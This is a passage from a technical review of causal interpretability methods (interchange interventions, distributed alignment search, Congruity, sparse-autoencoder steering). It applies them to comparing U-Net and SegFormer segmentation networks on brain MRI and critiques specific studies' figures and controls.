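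A patch that merely damages the network could also produce "same", so the researcher also needs swaps that should give "different". Patching the first shape from an image of two squares into an image of two circles should change the answer from "same" to "different". Replacing the circle in the base image above with a triangle should leave the answer as "different".

An interchange intervention is activation patching with a prediction made in advance. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. If there are two equally common answers, guessing scores 50%.

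Causal abstraction is the relation these tests look for. Let N be the network, A the algorithm, and τ a translation from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. A is a causal abstraction of N if

$$\tau\big(N_{I \leftarrow i}(x)\big) = A_{\tau(I \leftarrow i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

for every input x and every intervention that sets activations I to values i. In other words, changing the network and then translating the result gives the same values as translating first and then changing the algorithm. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, note that networks trained on complex tasks are unlikely to meet this standard exactly, and they use IIA to measure how close a network comes. A low score can also mean that the researcher looked for the variable in the wrong place.

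### Learning where a network stores a variable

Geiger and colleagues illustrate that problem with a tiny network. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. It computes two activations,

$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$$

and answers "true" if they add up to more than 1.8. This gives the right answer for all four inputs. Suppose the proposed algorithm stores the two inputs separately before combining them. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping the first variable gives (1, 1), so the network should answer "true". But copying $h_1$ from the source gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network answers "false".

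The swap fails because each activation mixes the two inputs. Rotating the pair of activations by 20 degrees undoes the mixing, so the first coordinate equals $x_1$ and the second equals $x_2$. If the researcher swaps the first rotated coordinate and then rotates back, the activations become 0.60 and 1.28. These add to 1.88, and the network outputs "true".

Geiger and colleagues knew the right rotation because they had built the network. For a trained network, distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it:

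1. Choose an algorithm, one of its variables, a layer of the network, and the number of coordinates k that should hold the variable.
2. Run the network on a base image and a source image, and record the layer's activations in both runs.
3. Rotate both sets of activations with a matrix R, replace the first k coordinates of the base with those of the source, and rotate back. (MAS makes the same exchange between two networks.)
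4. Let the later layers compute an answer from the new activations, and compare it with the algorithm's answer after the same swap.
5. Adjust R by gradient descent to bring the two answers closer, keeping the network's weights fixed, and repeat for many pairs of images.
6. Measure IIA on pairs that played no part in the training.

*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version called Boundless DAS, which also learns how many coordinates to swap. Like other patches, these swaps can produce activations outside the natural range.

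Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a network trained to detect when two pairs of objects either both match or both fail to match. The network had three layers of 16 activations. For an algorithm that first computes whether each pair matches, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 in the first layer, 0.57 in the second and 0.50 in the third. Searching over groups of individual activations, without a rotation, gave at most 0.60. An algorithm that only stores the first object before computing the answer scored about 0.5 in every layer, although it solves the task equally well. These figures are the best of three runs, measured on the training pairs, so they may be somewhat high.

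### Vision transformers that judge sameness

*Beyond the Doors of Perception* (Lepori, Tartaglini et al., 2024) applies DAS to vision transformers that compare objects. In the first task, each image contains two objects, each with one of 16 shapes and one of 16 colours, and the model has to determine whether they match in both shape and colour. In the second task, each image contains two pairs of objects. The model has to compare the objects within each pair and then compare the two results, so an image with two mismatched pairs counts as "same".

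The main models had nearly the same 12-layer design but different pretraining. Lepori and colleagues fine-tuned each on 6,400 images per task and also trained one from scratch. They placed each object to fill exactly four image patches, so they could intervene on one without changing the other.

They first measured how much attention each head sent from an object's patches to patches outside that object. In the model with CLIP pretraining, attention within objects peaked in layer 3 (counting from 0). Attention to the other object in the pair peaked in layer 6 for the first task and layer 5 for the second, where attention between the two pairs peaked later still. Lepori and colleagues call the earlier part a perceptual stage and the later part a relational stage. The table shows which models had this pattern, along with their test accuracy on both tasks and on photorealistic images of two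 objects that they had not trained on:

| Pretraining | Images (millions) | Two stages | Two objects | Two pairs | Photorealistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (captions) | 400 | Yes | 99.3% | 98.3% | 93.9% |
| DINOv2 (no labels) | 142 | Yes | 99.5% | 98.2% | 48.0% |
| ImageNet (labels) | 14.2 | Loosely | 97.5% | 89.3% | 53.0% |
| MAE (filling in hidden patches) | 1.28 | No | 98.0% | 93.4% | 52.4% |
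| DINO (no labels) | 1.28 | No | 95.6% | 87.7% | 50.9% |
| None | 0 | No | 80.5% | 50.1% | 49.9% |

The MAE model did slightly better than the ImageNet model on both tasks without showing the two stages, so good accuracy doesn't require this attention pattern. The pattern doesn't guarantee good accuracy either, since the DINOv2 model also had two stages on the photorealistic images, where it did no better than guessing.

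Attention patterns show where information could flow but not what the model does with it, so Lepori and colleagues used DAS to look for one set of rotated coordinates that held an object's shape and another that held its colour. To test colour, they took a base image whose objects differed only in colour and a source image with the colour needed to make them match. As in the example above, both images had the answer "different", but the algorithm predicted "same" after the colour coordinates were swapped.

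In the early layers of the CLIP and DINOv2 models, Lepori and colleagues could change an object's colour without disturbing its shape, or its shape without disturbing its colour. The other models separated the two properties less clearly. From layer 5 of the CLIP model onwards, swaps at the objects' patches succeeded no more often than chance. As a control, they copied from the wrong object in the source image, and this also did no better than chance. They applied DAS to the running sum of activations rather than inside a feed-forward layer, to guard against the kind of illusion that Makelov and colleagues found.

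To test how general the comparison was, Lepori and colleagues gave both objects the same artificial colour or shape and checked whether the model now judged them to match. This worked best when they created the new value by adding the activations of two real objects. Averaging them worked less well, values drawn from the usual range of each coordinate worked only occasionally, and random values never worked. The model therefore hadn't just memorised the 256 objects, but its comparison didn't extend to arbitrary values.

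For the task with two pairs, they trained a linear classifier to tell from the activations whether a pair matched. At layer 5 of the CLIP model, adding the classifier's "different" direction to the activations of a matching pair reliably reversed the model's judgement of that pair, while adding the "same" direction to a matching pair had little effect. In deeper layers the classifier stayed accurate but the intervention stopped working, much as Huang and Chang found for counting. The intervention also worked in the DINOv2 model, but much less well in the ImageNet, DINO and MAE models.

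Lepori and colleagues also tried to induce the two stages during training. They trained models from scratch with one reward for storing shape and colour separately and another for attending first within objects and then between them. With only 32 of the 256 combinations of shape and colour in the training images, accuracy on the two-object task rose from 76.5% to 94.6% with the first reward and 93.9% with the second. On the task with two pairs, neither reward alone raised accuracy above 55%, but the two together raised it above 90%. The stages evidently make the tasks easier to learn, though the MAE model's accuracy suggests that models can also succeed without them.

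The study compares types of pretraining within one architecture. Lepori and colleagues suspect that the amount of pretraining data matters more than the training objective, but the two varied together, so the study can't separate their effects. It also includes no convolutional networks, so it can't show whether architecture affects the algorithm. The algorithm uses only shapes, colours and comparisons, so a researcher could test for it in a convolutional network with the same images and swaps.

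### One algorithm in different components

A convolutional network would have to carry out such an algorithm with different parts. One possible division of the work is:

| Step | Transformer | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Store each shape | Some coordinates of the vectors at the object's patches | Several channels at the object's positions |
| Bring the shapes together | An attention head in a middle layer | Downsampling, until one filter's window covers both objects |
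| Compare them | A feed-forward block | A later convolution |

The researcher would learn a separate rotation for each network. If swapping the first shape leads to the predicted answer in both, the networks carry out the same algorithm at this level of detail, even though no part of one corresponds to a part of the other. The networks could still combine information about the shapes at different layers, because the layer would have to depend on the distance between the objects only in the convolutional network. This would be a difference in implementation rather than in the algorithm.

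The level of detail matters because two networks can match the same coarse algorithm but differ on a finer one. Suppose one network compares the shapes early and stores only the result, "same" or "different", while another stores both shapes and compares them in its last layer. In either network, copying everything stored during a source run into another run makes that run produce the source's answer. Both networks therefore match a coarse algorithm with a single variable for the relation between the shapes.

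Now the researcher swaps only the half of the second network's stored information that represents the first shape. With the base and source images from the earlier table, the network's answer becomes "same". The first network has no such half to swap, because it has already discarded the individual shapes.

Geiger and colleagues found both cases in practice. In the network that compared two pairs of objects, they located the coordinates that encoded whether the left pair matched, then searched within them for the identity of the first object. The IIA for that identity was only 0.51, so the coordinates appeared to encode the relation and not the objects. In a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, they found a variable that seemed to encode whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal", with an IIA of 1.00. This variable was in fact a record of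 the two words, since they could swap the identity of a single word within it with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98.

A variable that records only "tumour" or "healthy" would be as uninformative for comparing a U-Net and SegFormer as in MAS. An algorithm with a variable for the brightness of the tumour's rim would be a harder test and might fit only one of the two networks. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, report that some researchers accept an explanation as mechanistic only if it covers the complete causal path from input to output, so matching one variable in one layer wouldn't meet their standard.

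### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

DAS uses a rotation, which assumes that each variable lies along straight directions in activation space, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any invertible function can replace the rotation, then under certain assumptions every algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. The test would then reveal nothing about how a particular network works.

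For example, a network could memorise the answers for all 256 ordered pairs of 16 shapes and store an unrelated random vector for each pair. A flexible map can translate the vector for "circle, square" into two separate shapes, replace the first with "square", and translate the result into the vector for "square, square". The network then gives its memorised answer, "same", and passes the test, even though it never stored the two shapes separately. The map separated them, which a rotation generally couldn't do with random vectors.

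The theorem has five assumptions. The set of possible inputs must be countable, which is true of digital images because each pixel has a limited number of values. Every layer must keep different inputs distinct and have some activations that lead to each possible output. The network's layers must have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and the network must solve the task. Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable and show that transformers with random weights almost surely keep inputs distinct, if one ignores rounding. It is less certain that a U-Net keeps inputs distinct, because downsampling and setting negative values to zero can give two images the same activations.

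Sutter and colleagues then checked whether such maps can be learned in practice. They repeated Geiger and colleagues' experiment on pairs of objects but replaced the rotation with a small invertible neural network. IIA no longer declined from the first layer to the third, so the rotation's apparent success in locating the variables depended on the choice of map. IIA exceeded 80% even when the network under study had random weights.

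Sutter and colleagues found the same problem in language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using the name-completion task that Makelov and colleagues had studied. A flexible map reached perfect IIA in models with random weights. It could also match the algorithm to the two smallest trained models, which had failed to learn the task. However, flexible maps didn't fit every algorithm in practice. In the network that compared pairs of objects, IIA stayed at about 50% for the algorithm that stores only the first object. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the map still being too small.

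One reply, which Sutter and colleagues discuss, is that the theorem proves only that a suitable map exists. The map in the proof needs perfect information about the network and amounts to extreme overfitting, so a researcher might never learn it from limited data. However, the maps that Sutter and colleagues learned also scored well on held-out examples of the same kind as the training examples, which weakens this reply. Testing a map on shapes absent from its training data would be more demanding.

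Another reply is to allow only rotations. Sutter and colleagues agree that the theorem's problem doesn't arise with linear maps, and in the 410-million-parameter model a linear map came close to perfect IIA only after full training. But rotations can still raise IIA in untrained networks. Geiger and colleagues found that DAS could not do this in small networks, but could once the layers were orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input. Rotations can also miss variables that are encoded nonlinearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks encode some information this way. If SegFormer stored a tumour's size along a straight line and a U-Net stored it along a curve, a rotation might find the variable only in SegFormer, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the algorithms differ.

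Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how flexible the map should be. They compare this to an older, unresolved debate about how complex a classifier should be when researchers use it to read information from activations. A researcher comparing architectures can at least try the same series of increasingly flexible maps on both networks and on untrained copies of each. If a simple map works for both trained networks but for neither untrained copy, the claim that the networks share an algorithm is much more credible than if only the most flexible map works.

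### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

All these tests require the researcher to propose an algorithm, which is hard for tasks like segmentation. Even if the proposed algorithm matches well, others may fit too. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) cite *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) for the finding that one algorithm can fit many circuits and one circuit can fit many algorithms. Sun and Toneva therefore propose a test of whether two networks share an algorithm that doesn't require the researcher to specify it.

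Sun and Toneva call an algorithm at a chosen level of detail an "interpretation", and any network that fits it an "implementation". Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations. To allow for partial equivalence, they measure the distance between the two sets of implementations, defined as the largest distance from an implementation in either set to its nearest counterpart in the other.

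The Congruity test uses samples of implementations because no one can list them all. For each network, the researcher finds components that make no difference to its behaviour on the task and changes them to create copies that should still carry out the same algorithm. The researcher then checks whether one copy's activations are closer to those of another copy of the same network or to those of the other network. Two sets of activations are closer if a linear map can convert one into the other with less error. If the networks share an algorithm, each result should be about equally common.

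Each of n rounds makes one such comparison for each network. If s is the number of comparisons in which the copy of the same network is at least as close, the score is

$$\text{Congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

With 100 rounds there are 200 comparisons. The score is 0 if copies of the same network are closer in all 200, and 1 if they are closer in 100.

The altered copies would let Congruity distinguish the tiny shape and colour networks, which CKA could not do. Congruity would vary the unused colour activation in copies of the shape network and the unused shape activation in copies of the colour network. Copies of the shape network would then have only shape in common, and copies of the colour network would have only colour in common, so the score would be 0.

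The method depends on identifying unused components correctly. A researcher who mistakes a pair of duplicates for unused components could change both and alter the algorithm.

Sun and Toneva also prove limits on how far the distance between activations, $d_{repr}$, can differ from the distance between interpretations, $d_{interp}$:

$$\frac{d_{repr} - (\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \Delta)}{L + 1} \;\le\; d_{interp} \;\le\; \kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + 2\omega + d_{repr} + \delta_1 + \delta_2 + \Delta$$

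Each κ is the largest distance between two implementations of the same interpretation, and Δ is an upper bound on the difference between the networks' outputs. Each δ is the error of a linear map from a layer's activations to the network's output, or from the output to the activations. L measures how strongly a change in a circuit can affect the activations, and ω is the error in using activations to estimate the distance between implementations.

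These limits can be far apart. With invented values of 0.5 for $d_{repr}$, 0.2 for $\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \Delta$, 2 for L, 1 for each κ and 0.05 for ω, $d_{interp}$ could be anywhere from 0.1 to 2.8. Segmentation networks may have an especially large δ, because a U-Net's early channels contain edges and textures that no one could recover from the final mask. The proofs also treat a network as a chain in which each layer depends only on the one before. To fit a U-Net into this form, a researcher would have to treat the activations carried by its skip connections as part of every layer those connections bypass.

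A third result is that the test should detect different interpretations unless implementations of the same interpretation vary too much, or implementations of two different interpretations happen to have similar activations.

To test Congruity on networks whose algorithms were known, Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two rely on counting or finding duplicates. For each algorithm, they produced 100 transformers with two to six layers and varying widths, all at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm, and it averaged 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms and 0.01 between those and the other two. The score therefore also reflected how closely related the algorithms were.

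They then tested GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of language models, on the name-completion task. Earlier studies had found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, although two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models. Models within a family also share training data and design, which could account for some of the similarity.

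A third experiment compared two tasks within GPT-2, predicting the next word or symbol and naming a word's part of speech. The score was 0.48 over all predictions and significantly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation. Sun and Toneva had expected this because predicting these symbols depends mostly on grammar.

Sun and Toneva write that their framework doesn't depend on the type of input, but they tested it only on transformers that process sequences. A low Congruity score between a U-Net and SegFormer might reflect their different architectures rather than different algorithms. One way to check is to train both to follow the same known algorithm with the method in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), which teaches a network to respond to interchange interventions as a chosen algorithm would. If Congruity is still low for that pair,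 a low score for two ordinary segmentation networks is not evidence that their algorithms differ.

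## Case studies of segmentation networks

Researchers have developed stitching, distributed alignment search and Congruity mostly on image classifiers and language models. Among segmentation studies, *Med-SegLens* (Ahmed et al., ICML 2026) comes closest to comparing the internal mechanisms of a U-Net and a SegFormer. Ahmed and colleagues intervened on both networks but compared the two architectures using only recorded activations.

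### How Med-SegLens works

Ahmed and colleagues used T1-weighted MRI scans, one of several standard types, from four groups of people:

| Group | Scans | Classes to label |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy adults | 576 | Eight brain structures and background |
| Adults with glioma, a type of brain tumour | 1,251 | Three tumour regions and background |
| Children with glioma | 99 | The same |
| Patients with glioma in sub-Saharan Africa | 60 | The same |

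The three tumour regions are the necrotic core (dead tissue), the enhancing tumour (which brightens after an injection of contrast agent) and the oedema (swelling around the tumour). A separate SegFormer was trained on each group, with U-Net as a convolutional baseline. Sparse autoencoders were then trained on activations from a middle layer.

To label the latents automatically, they took the images on which each latent was most active and measured where in the image the activity fell. One of the measures is the share of a latent's activity that lies inside the expert's region for class c:

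$$p_c = \frac{\sum_{(i,j) \in M_c} h_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} h_{ij}}$$

Here $h_{ij}$ is the latent's activation at position (i, j) and $M_c$ is the region. Other measures are how much activity lies on a boundary, how spread out it is, and how deep in the brain it is. A "tumour latent" is therefore a latent that is active where tumours are.

### Latent activity in the two architectures

To compare the architectures, Ahmed and colleagues ran both networks on 100 adult glioma cases and added up the activity of tumour, background and boundary latents. Tumour latents accounted for 28.8% of the activity in SegFormer and 2.8% in the U-Net. They conclude that the U-Net relies almost exclusively on background latents, but they didn't change any latents in this experiment, so it measures activity rather than reliance.

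Tumour latents can be ten times as active in one network as in another yet contribute almost equally to the tumour score. If each percentage point of activity raised the score by 0.5 in the U-Net and by 0.05 in SegFormer, the total contributions would be 1.40 and 1.44.

The choice of layer could also explain part of the gap. In a SegFormer trained on the children's scans, Ahmed and colleagues found that early-layer latents were diffuse and followed the edge of the brain, while late-layer latents were concentrated on tumours. The share of tumour latents thus depends on how far the computation has progressed, and a middle layer of a U-Net may be at an earlier stage than a middle layer of SegFormer. Alternatively, the U-Net may encode tumours in a form that its autoencoder failed to capture.

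### Latents shared between datasets

Ahmed and colleagues also compared SegFormers trained on different groups of patients. Each latent has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which determines what it adds to the reconstruction. They computed the cosine similarity C between every latent in one autoencoder and every latent in another, separately for the encoder and decoder vectors. The Hungarian algorithm then found the one-to-one pairing π with the highest total similarity in each case. A latent i counts as shared if both pairings give it the same partner and both similarities are high:

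$$\pi^{enc}(i) = \pi^{dec}(i), \qquad C^{enc}_{i,\pi(i)} \ge 0.8, \qquad C^{dec}_{i,\pi(i)} \ge 0.8$$

The percentages of shared latents were:

| | Children | Sub-Saharan Africa | Healthy adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults with glioma | 58.9 | 43.2 | 36.1 |
| Children | | 33.9 | 28.9 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | | | 19.2 |

None of these figures are for the U-Net. The method compares vectors number by number, so it works only if both networks' activation vectors have the same length and each index has the same meaning in both.

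Even two SegFormers that started from different random weights would not normally meet that condition. Two random vectors of 320 numbers typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.06 of zero, and the best match among 5,000 would be only about 0.2. The large overlaps suggest that the networks started from the same weights, probably pretrained ones. If so, some shared latents may come from pretraining rather than from what the networks learned about brains.

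The percentages also need a baseline, the overlap between two SegFormers trained on the same adult scans with different random seeds. Ahmed and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose (2025), who found that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. If two runs on adult scans shared only 60% of their latents, an overlap of 58.9% between adults and children would not indicate a difference between the groups. The low figures for the sub-Saharan group, which Ahmed and colleagues attribute to scanners and image quality, could also reflect its small training set of 60 scans.

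Ahmed and colleagues tested the role of shared latents by passing the same activations through the adult and children's autoencoders, then using the children's values for the shared latents when reconstructing the adult activations. The activity kept its spatial pattern after this swap, but became diffuse or absent when they swapped unshared latents. They describe this as causal evidence that shared latents are transferable mechanisms. However, shared latents have nearly parallel encoder vectors by definition, so they give similar values for the same input, and swapping them changes little regardless of what they do in the network.

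Steering provided better evidence. Scaling latents specific to the adult SegFormer changed its Dice scores strongly on adults but only weakly on children and the sub-Saharan group. Scaling the latents shared by all the networks had about as little effect as scaling random ones, so a latent can evidently appear in every network and still have little influence on the tumour mask. Automated labelling suggested that these shared latents mostly represent background, boundaries and stable anatomy.

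### Steering failed segmentations

Ahmed and colleagues next selected the 60 cases with the lowest scores in each tumour group and multiplied SegFormer's most active latents by factors from 0.25 to 5. They compared the results with two ways of correcting a finished mask. Connected-component filtering deletes small isolated regions, and uncertainty filtering deletes labels that the network is unsure of. The last four rows give mean Dice scores:

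| | Adults | Children | Sub-Saharan Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures recovered by steering | 70.6% | 60.0% | 63.3% |
| No correction | 25.3 | 58.8 | 59.2 |
| Connected-component filtering | 25.7 | 47.4 | 55.7 |
| Uncertainty filtering | 27.5 | 47.5 | 56.4 |
| Latent steering | 43.0 | 62.0 | 63.8 |

The recovery rates are more impressive than the scores for two of the three groups. Steering raised the average score by 17.7 points for adults but by only 3.2 for children and 4.6 for the sub-Saharan group. Both filters made results worse for those two groups, so steering is better compared with no correction there. The adult recovery rate also doesn't match the stated sample of 60, because 42 recoveries would be 70.0% and 43 would be 71.7%.

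Most of the latents that corrected these failures were background latents, and amplifying them removed tumour labels from healthy tissue. This makes the comparison with the U-Net harder to interpret. If background latents help determine SegFormer's tumour mask, a U-Net whose activity is mostly in background latents may also be using them to find tumours.

### Cases that don't match their baseline

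Oedema was the adult network's weakest class, with an average Dice score of 65, against 80 for enhancing tumour and 81 for necrotic core. Radiologists usually look for oedema on other types of MRI, so T1-weighted scans may contain too little evidence of it in some cases. Ahmed and colleagues selected 2,844 adult cases with an oedema Dice score below 50. Since there were only 1,251 adult scans, these cases must be slices, many of them from the same patients.

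Steering reportedly recovered 1,344 (47%) of the slices that had scored below 50, and raised oedema Dice from 65.8 to 69.1. The 65.8 baseline can't be the average for those slices, since they all scored below 50. Pooling their pixels before computing the score wouldn't explain it either, because pooled Dice is a weighted average of the individual scores. The baseline is close to the adult average of 65, so the comparison may cover the whole adult dataset. If so, the gain on the selected slices could be much larger than 3.3 points, but it can't be calculated without the total number of slices.

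The best intervention also depended on the type of error. Suppressing oedema latents corrected slices with too much predicted oedema, amplifying them helped where oedema was missing from the prediction, and setting them to zero worked best where both errors occurred. Identifying the error type requires the expert's mask, which is not available when a hospital uses the network.

Choosing the steering strength raises a similar problem. Ahmed and colleagues tried a range of strengths and scored the results against the known masks. They acknowledge that true Dice scores wouldn't be available in practice and suggest choosing the strength from the network's uncertainty or the predicted tumour size, but they don't report testing either method.

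Choosing a setting for each slice after seeing its mask can improve results even when no single setting helps much. If amplification helps half of the slices and harms the rest, while suppression does the reverse, picking the better setting for each slice improves them all. Even a single strength for the whole group should be chosen on separate patients, because a strength chosen on the test cases partly fits their peculiarities.

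### Transfer between adults and children

The largest improvement came when Ahmed and colleagues ran the adult SegFormer on children's scans. They steered the oedema latents either by adding a constant to their activations or by multiplying them. They also ran the children's network on adult scans:

| | Adult network on children: oedema | All classes | Children's network on adults: oedema | All classes |
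|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 39.4 | 67.8 | 45.2 | 70.6 |
| Connected-component filtering | 60.0 | 69.3 | 22.0 | 54.7 |
| Uncertainty filtering | 39.6 | 68.0 | 45.1 | 70.6 |
| Adding a constant | 74.2 | 76.9 | 49.3 | 69.2 |
| Multiplying | 52.3 | 70.6 | 48.5 | 71.4 |

On the children's scans, adding a constant to the latents raised oedema Dice by 34.8 points compared with no correction. This was 14.2 points more than the 20.6-point gain from connected-component filtering, a simple post-processing step that does not use the network's activations. In the opposite direction, adding a constant raised oedema Dice by 4.1 points but lowered the average over all classes by 1.4 points. Multiplying the latents raised that average by only 0.8 points.

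The difference between the directions makes sense because the two networks made different errors. The adult network labelled far too much oedema in children, and only 22.2% of its oedema labels were correct. Lowering the oedema latents raised that share to 73.7%. The children's network missed oedema in adults, and restoring a missing region in the right place is harder than deleting a false one.

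A useful control would be to subtract a constant from the oedema score at the last layer, which also makes the network label less oedema but doesn't need an autoencoder. This change alone could produce a large gain. Under one common convention, a slice without oedema scores 100 if the network predicts none and 0 if it predicts even one pixel. If 70 of 100 slices had no oedema, a network that never predicted any would average at least 70. Ahmed and colleagues don't report this control, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement depended on finding the right latents.

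They tried strengths from −100 to 100, far beyond the factors they used on the failed cases, and extreme values may create activations that no scan produces. An autoencoder trained on adults may also reconstruct children's activations poorly, which would make steering less reliable. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) describes a safeguard for steering CLIP that measures each image's reconstruction error and leaves the image unsteered if the error is too high.

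Successful steering doesn't confirm that a latent's label is correct either. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey of work on language models, notes that a feature can be useful for control even when researchers are wrong about its mechanism. To show that the oedema latents normally produce the excess oedema, a researcher would have to check that these latents are unusually active on the affected slices and that lowering them to their usual level, but no further, removes the error.

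### What the U-Net interventions add

Ahmed and colleagues repeated the transfer experiment on U-Nets. Amplifying the relevant latents improved performance in both directions, which they take as confirmation that their method applies beyond SegFormer. They describe these results in one paragraph and a figure, without giving scores in the text.

Improving the adult SegFormer on children's scans required suppressing oedema latents, whereas the adult U-Net improved when its selected latents were amplified. The two models may use different mechanisms, or the U-Net's selected latents may oppose the oedema label, as SegFormer's background latents opposed false tumour labels. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing what the U-Net's latents respond to and how each one changes the score of each class. The experiment shows that steering can affect both architectures, but it doesn't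 compare how much each depends on tumour latents.

### Networks trained without their transformer blocks

An earlier attempt to measure what transformer blocks contribute to segmentation removed them completely. Roy, Koehler and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Utilization in Medical Image Segmentation Networks*, replaced the blocks in eight networks with simple linear operations that keep the activations in the right shape. (This work is unrelated to the autoencoder studies by Roy, Misra and colleagues.) They tested the networks on 300 scans of kidney tumours and 90 abdominal scans with eight labelled structures, using five different divisions of each dataset into training and test scans. The table gives average Dice scores:

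| Network | Parameters left | Kidney: original | Kidney: replaced | Abdomen: original | Abdomen: replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNETR | 8% | 82.0 | 74.7 | 76.0 | 72.5 |
| CoTr | 78% | 88.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 | 83.1 |
| SwinUNETR | 91% | 84.3 | 84.3 | 79.8 | 78.7 |
| UTNet | 81% | 81.4 | 81.4 | 82.9 | 82.4 |
| TransUNet | 20% | 81.5 | 81.6 | 82.8 | 83.0 |
| TransFuse | 45% | 81.7 | 82.5 | 81.7 | 83.6 |
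| TransBTS | 36% | 83.1 | 86.0 | 81.8 | 81.9 |
| nnFormer | 16% | 79.8 | 84.2 | 80.3 | 81.3 |

Only UNETR lost more than about one point. It had a large loss and kept only 8% of its parameters, but nnFormer kept only 16% and improved on both datasets. Roy and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on how a network combines its blocks, not simply on how large the blocks are. nnU-Net, a plain convolutional network, scored 89.3 and 85.0, higher than either version of any transformer-based network.

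Roy and colleagues almost certainly retrained the altered networks, though they don't say so explicitly. Without training, the new linear layers would have had random weights, and random layers in the middle of a trained network are very unlikely to have raised nnFormer's score by 4.4 points. They also describe the experiment as a measure of how well the remaining network can compensate.

The scores show what the remaining parts can learn to do, not what the original network relied on, as with the reduced networks in the study by Wald and colleagues. Suppose a network scores 84 on kidney tumours. A researcher replaces the transformer blocks' activations with their averages, without changing any weights, and the score falls to 30. The researcher then trains a new version without the blocks, and it also scores 84. The first result suggests that the original network depends on its transformer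 blocks. The second suggests that training can find another solution that doesn't need them.

Wald and colleagues asked whether transformer blocks contribute more when there is more training data. They trained nine networks, with and without the blocks, on between 1% and 100% of 1,000 CT scans and tested them on 251 others. With more data, the advantage of keeping the blocks grew in four networks, but not clearly in the other five.

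### Suppressing a latent without retraining

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) changed activations while leaving the weights fixed. To label everyday scenes, they trained only a linear layer on top of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. The model's mean intersection over union was 35.1, which they acknowledge is below the best available but consider good enough for studying interventions.

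They then trained an autoencoder with 24,576 latents on activations near the end of DINOv2. They found a latent that responded to sand in a photograph of a beach, and they suppressed this latent at every patch, not just the sandy ones. They changed only the latent's contribution to the activations, so reconstruction error didn't affect the result. The model relabelled the sand as "earth, ground" and "water", and its labels for the rest of the picture hardly changed.

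Other examples gave similar results. Suppressing a painting latent removed a framed painting from the segmentation, and suppressing a toilet latent removed a toilet. Suppressing a bed latent made the model label the pillows as "pillow" and the bedspread as "table". Suppressing a car latent removed all the cars and a van, so that latent evidently responds to something broader than the "car" class.

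These interventions act on the masks themselves, and applying them to the whole image was a good test of whether their effects stay within the expected region. But Stevens and colleagues present selected examples, not measurements over many photographs. They argue that interactive exploration has advantages over automatic scores, such as revealing how features interact, although it also lets a researcher choose latents and photographs that work well. To see how typical the beach photograph is, one could count how many sand pixels and other pixels change label over the whole test set, then repeat this with random latents of similar activity.

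Only DINOv2's last transformer layer and the linear classifier come after the intervention, so the model may already have recognised sand by that point. Suppressing the latent shows that the final label depends on it, but not how the earlier layers tell sand from soil. The study also does not include a convolutional network.

### Segmentation-like maps in image classifiers

A model can contain something that looks like a segmentation without having learned to segment. In *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* (2024), written in collaboration with Neel Nanda, Joseph examined a vision transformer trained to give one of 1,000 labels to a whole photograph. The model's classifier normally uses only the CLS token, but Joseph applied it to the vector at every patch. On a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet, the cat's patches were labelled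 "cat" and the toilet's patches "toilet". Some patches in other images were mislabelled, such as the centre of a green apple, which was labelled "bagel".

This technique, called the logit lens, can also show how the labels develop from layer to layer. In the cat photograph, it labeled the animal's patches "dog" before one late block and "cat" before the next. But the technique only reads activations, using a classifier trained on the CLS token rather than on patch vectors. The model's classifier receives only the CLS token, so setting every patch vector to zero after the last block would erase the map without changing the model's answer.

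In a separate experiment, Joseph replaced the output of one attention head at the CLS token, which switched the model's label from tabby cat to Border collie. The head gathers information from the patches showing the cat's ears and face. This is causal evidence about one classification, and Joseph lists whether the head does the same on other images as an open question. The experiment didn't test whether the model uses the segmentation-like map.

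### A causal study of object localisation

More systematic evidence comes from a related task, drawing a box around an object. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models* (Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig, 2026) studies two versions of LLaVA-1.5 and one of InternVL-3.5. These models pass image tokens from a vision transformer to a language model, which writes the box's coordinates as text.

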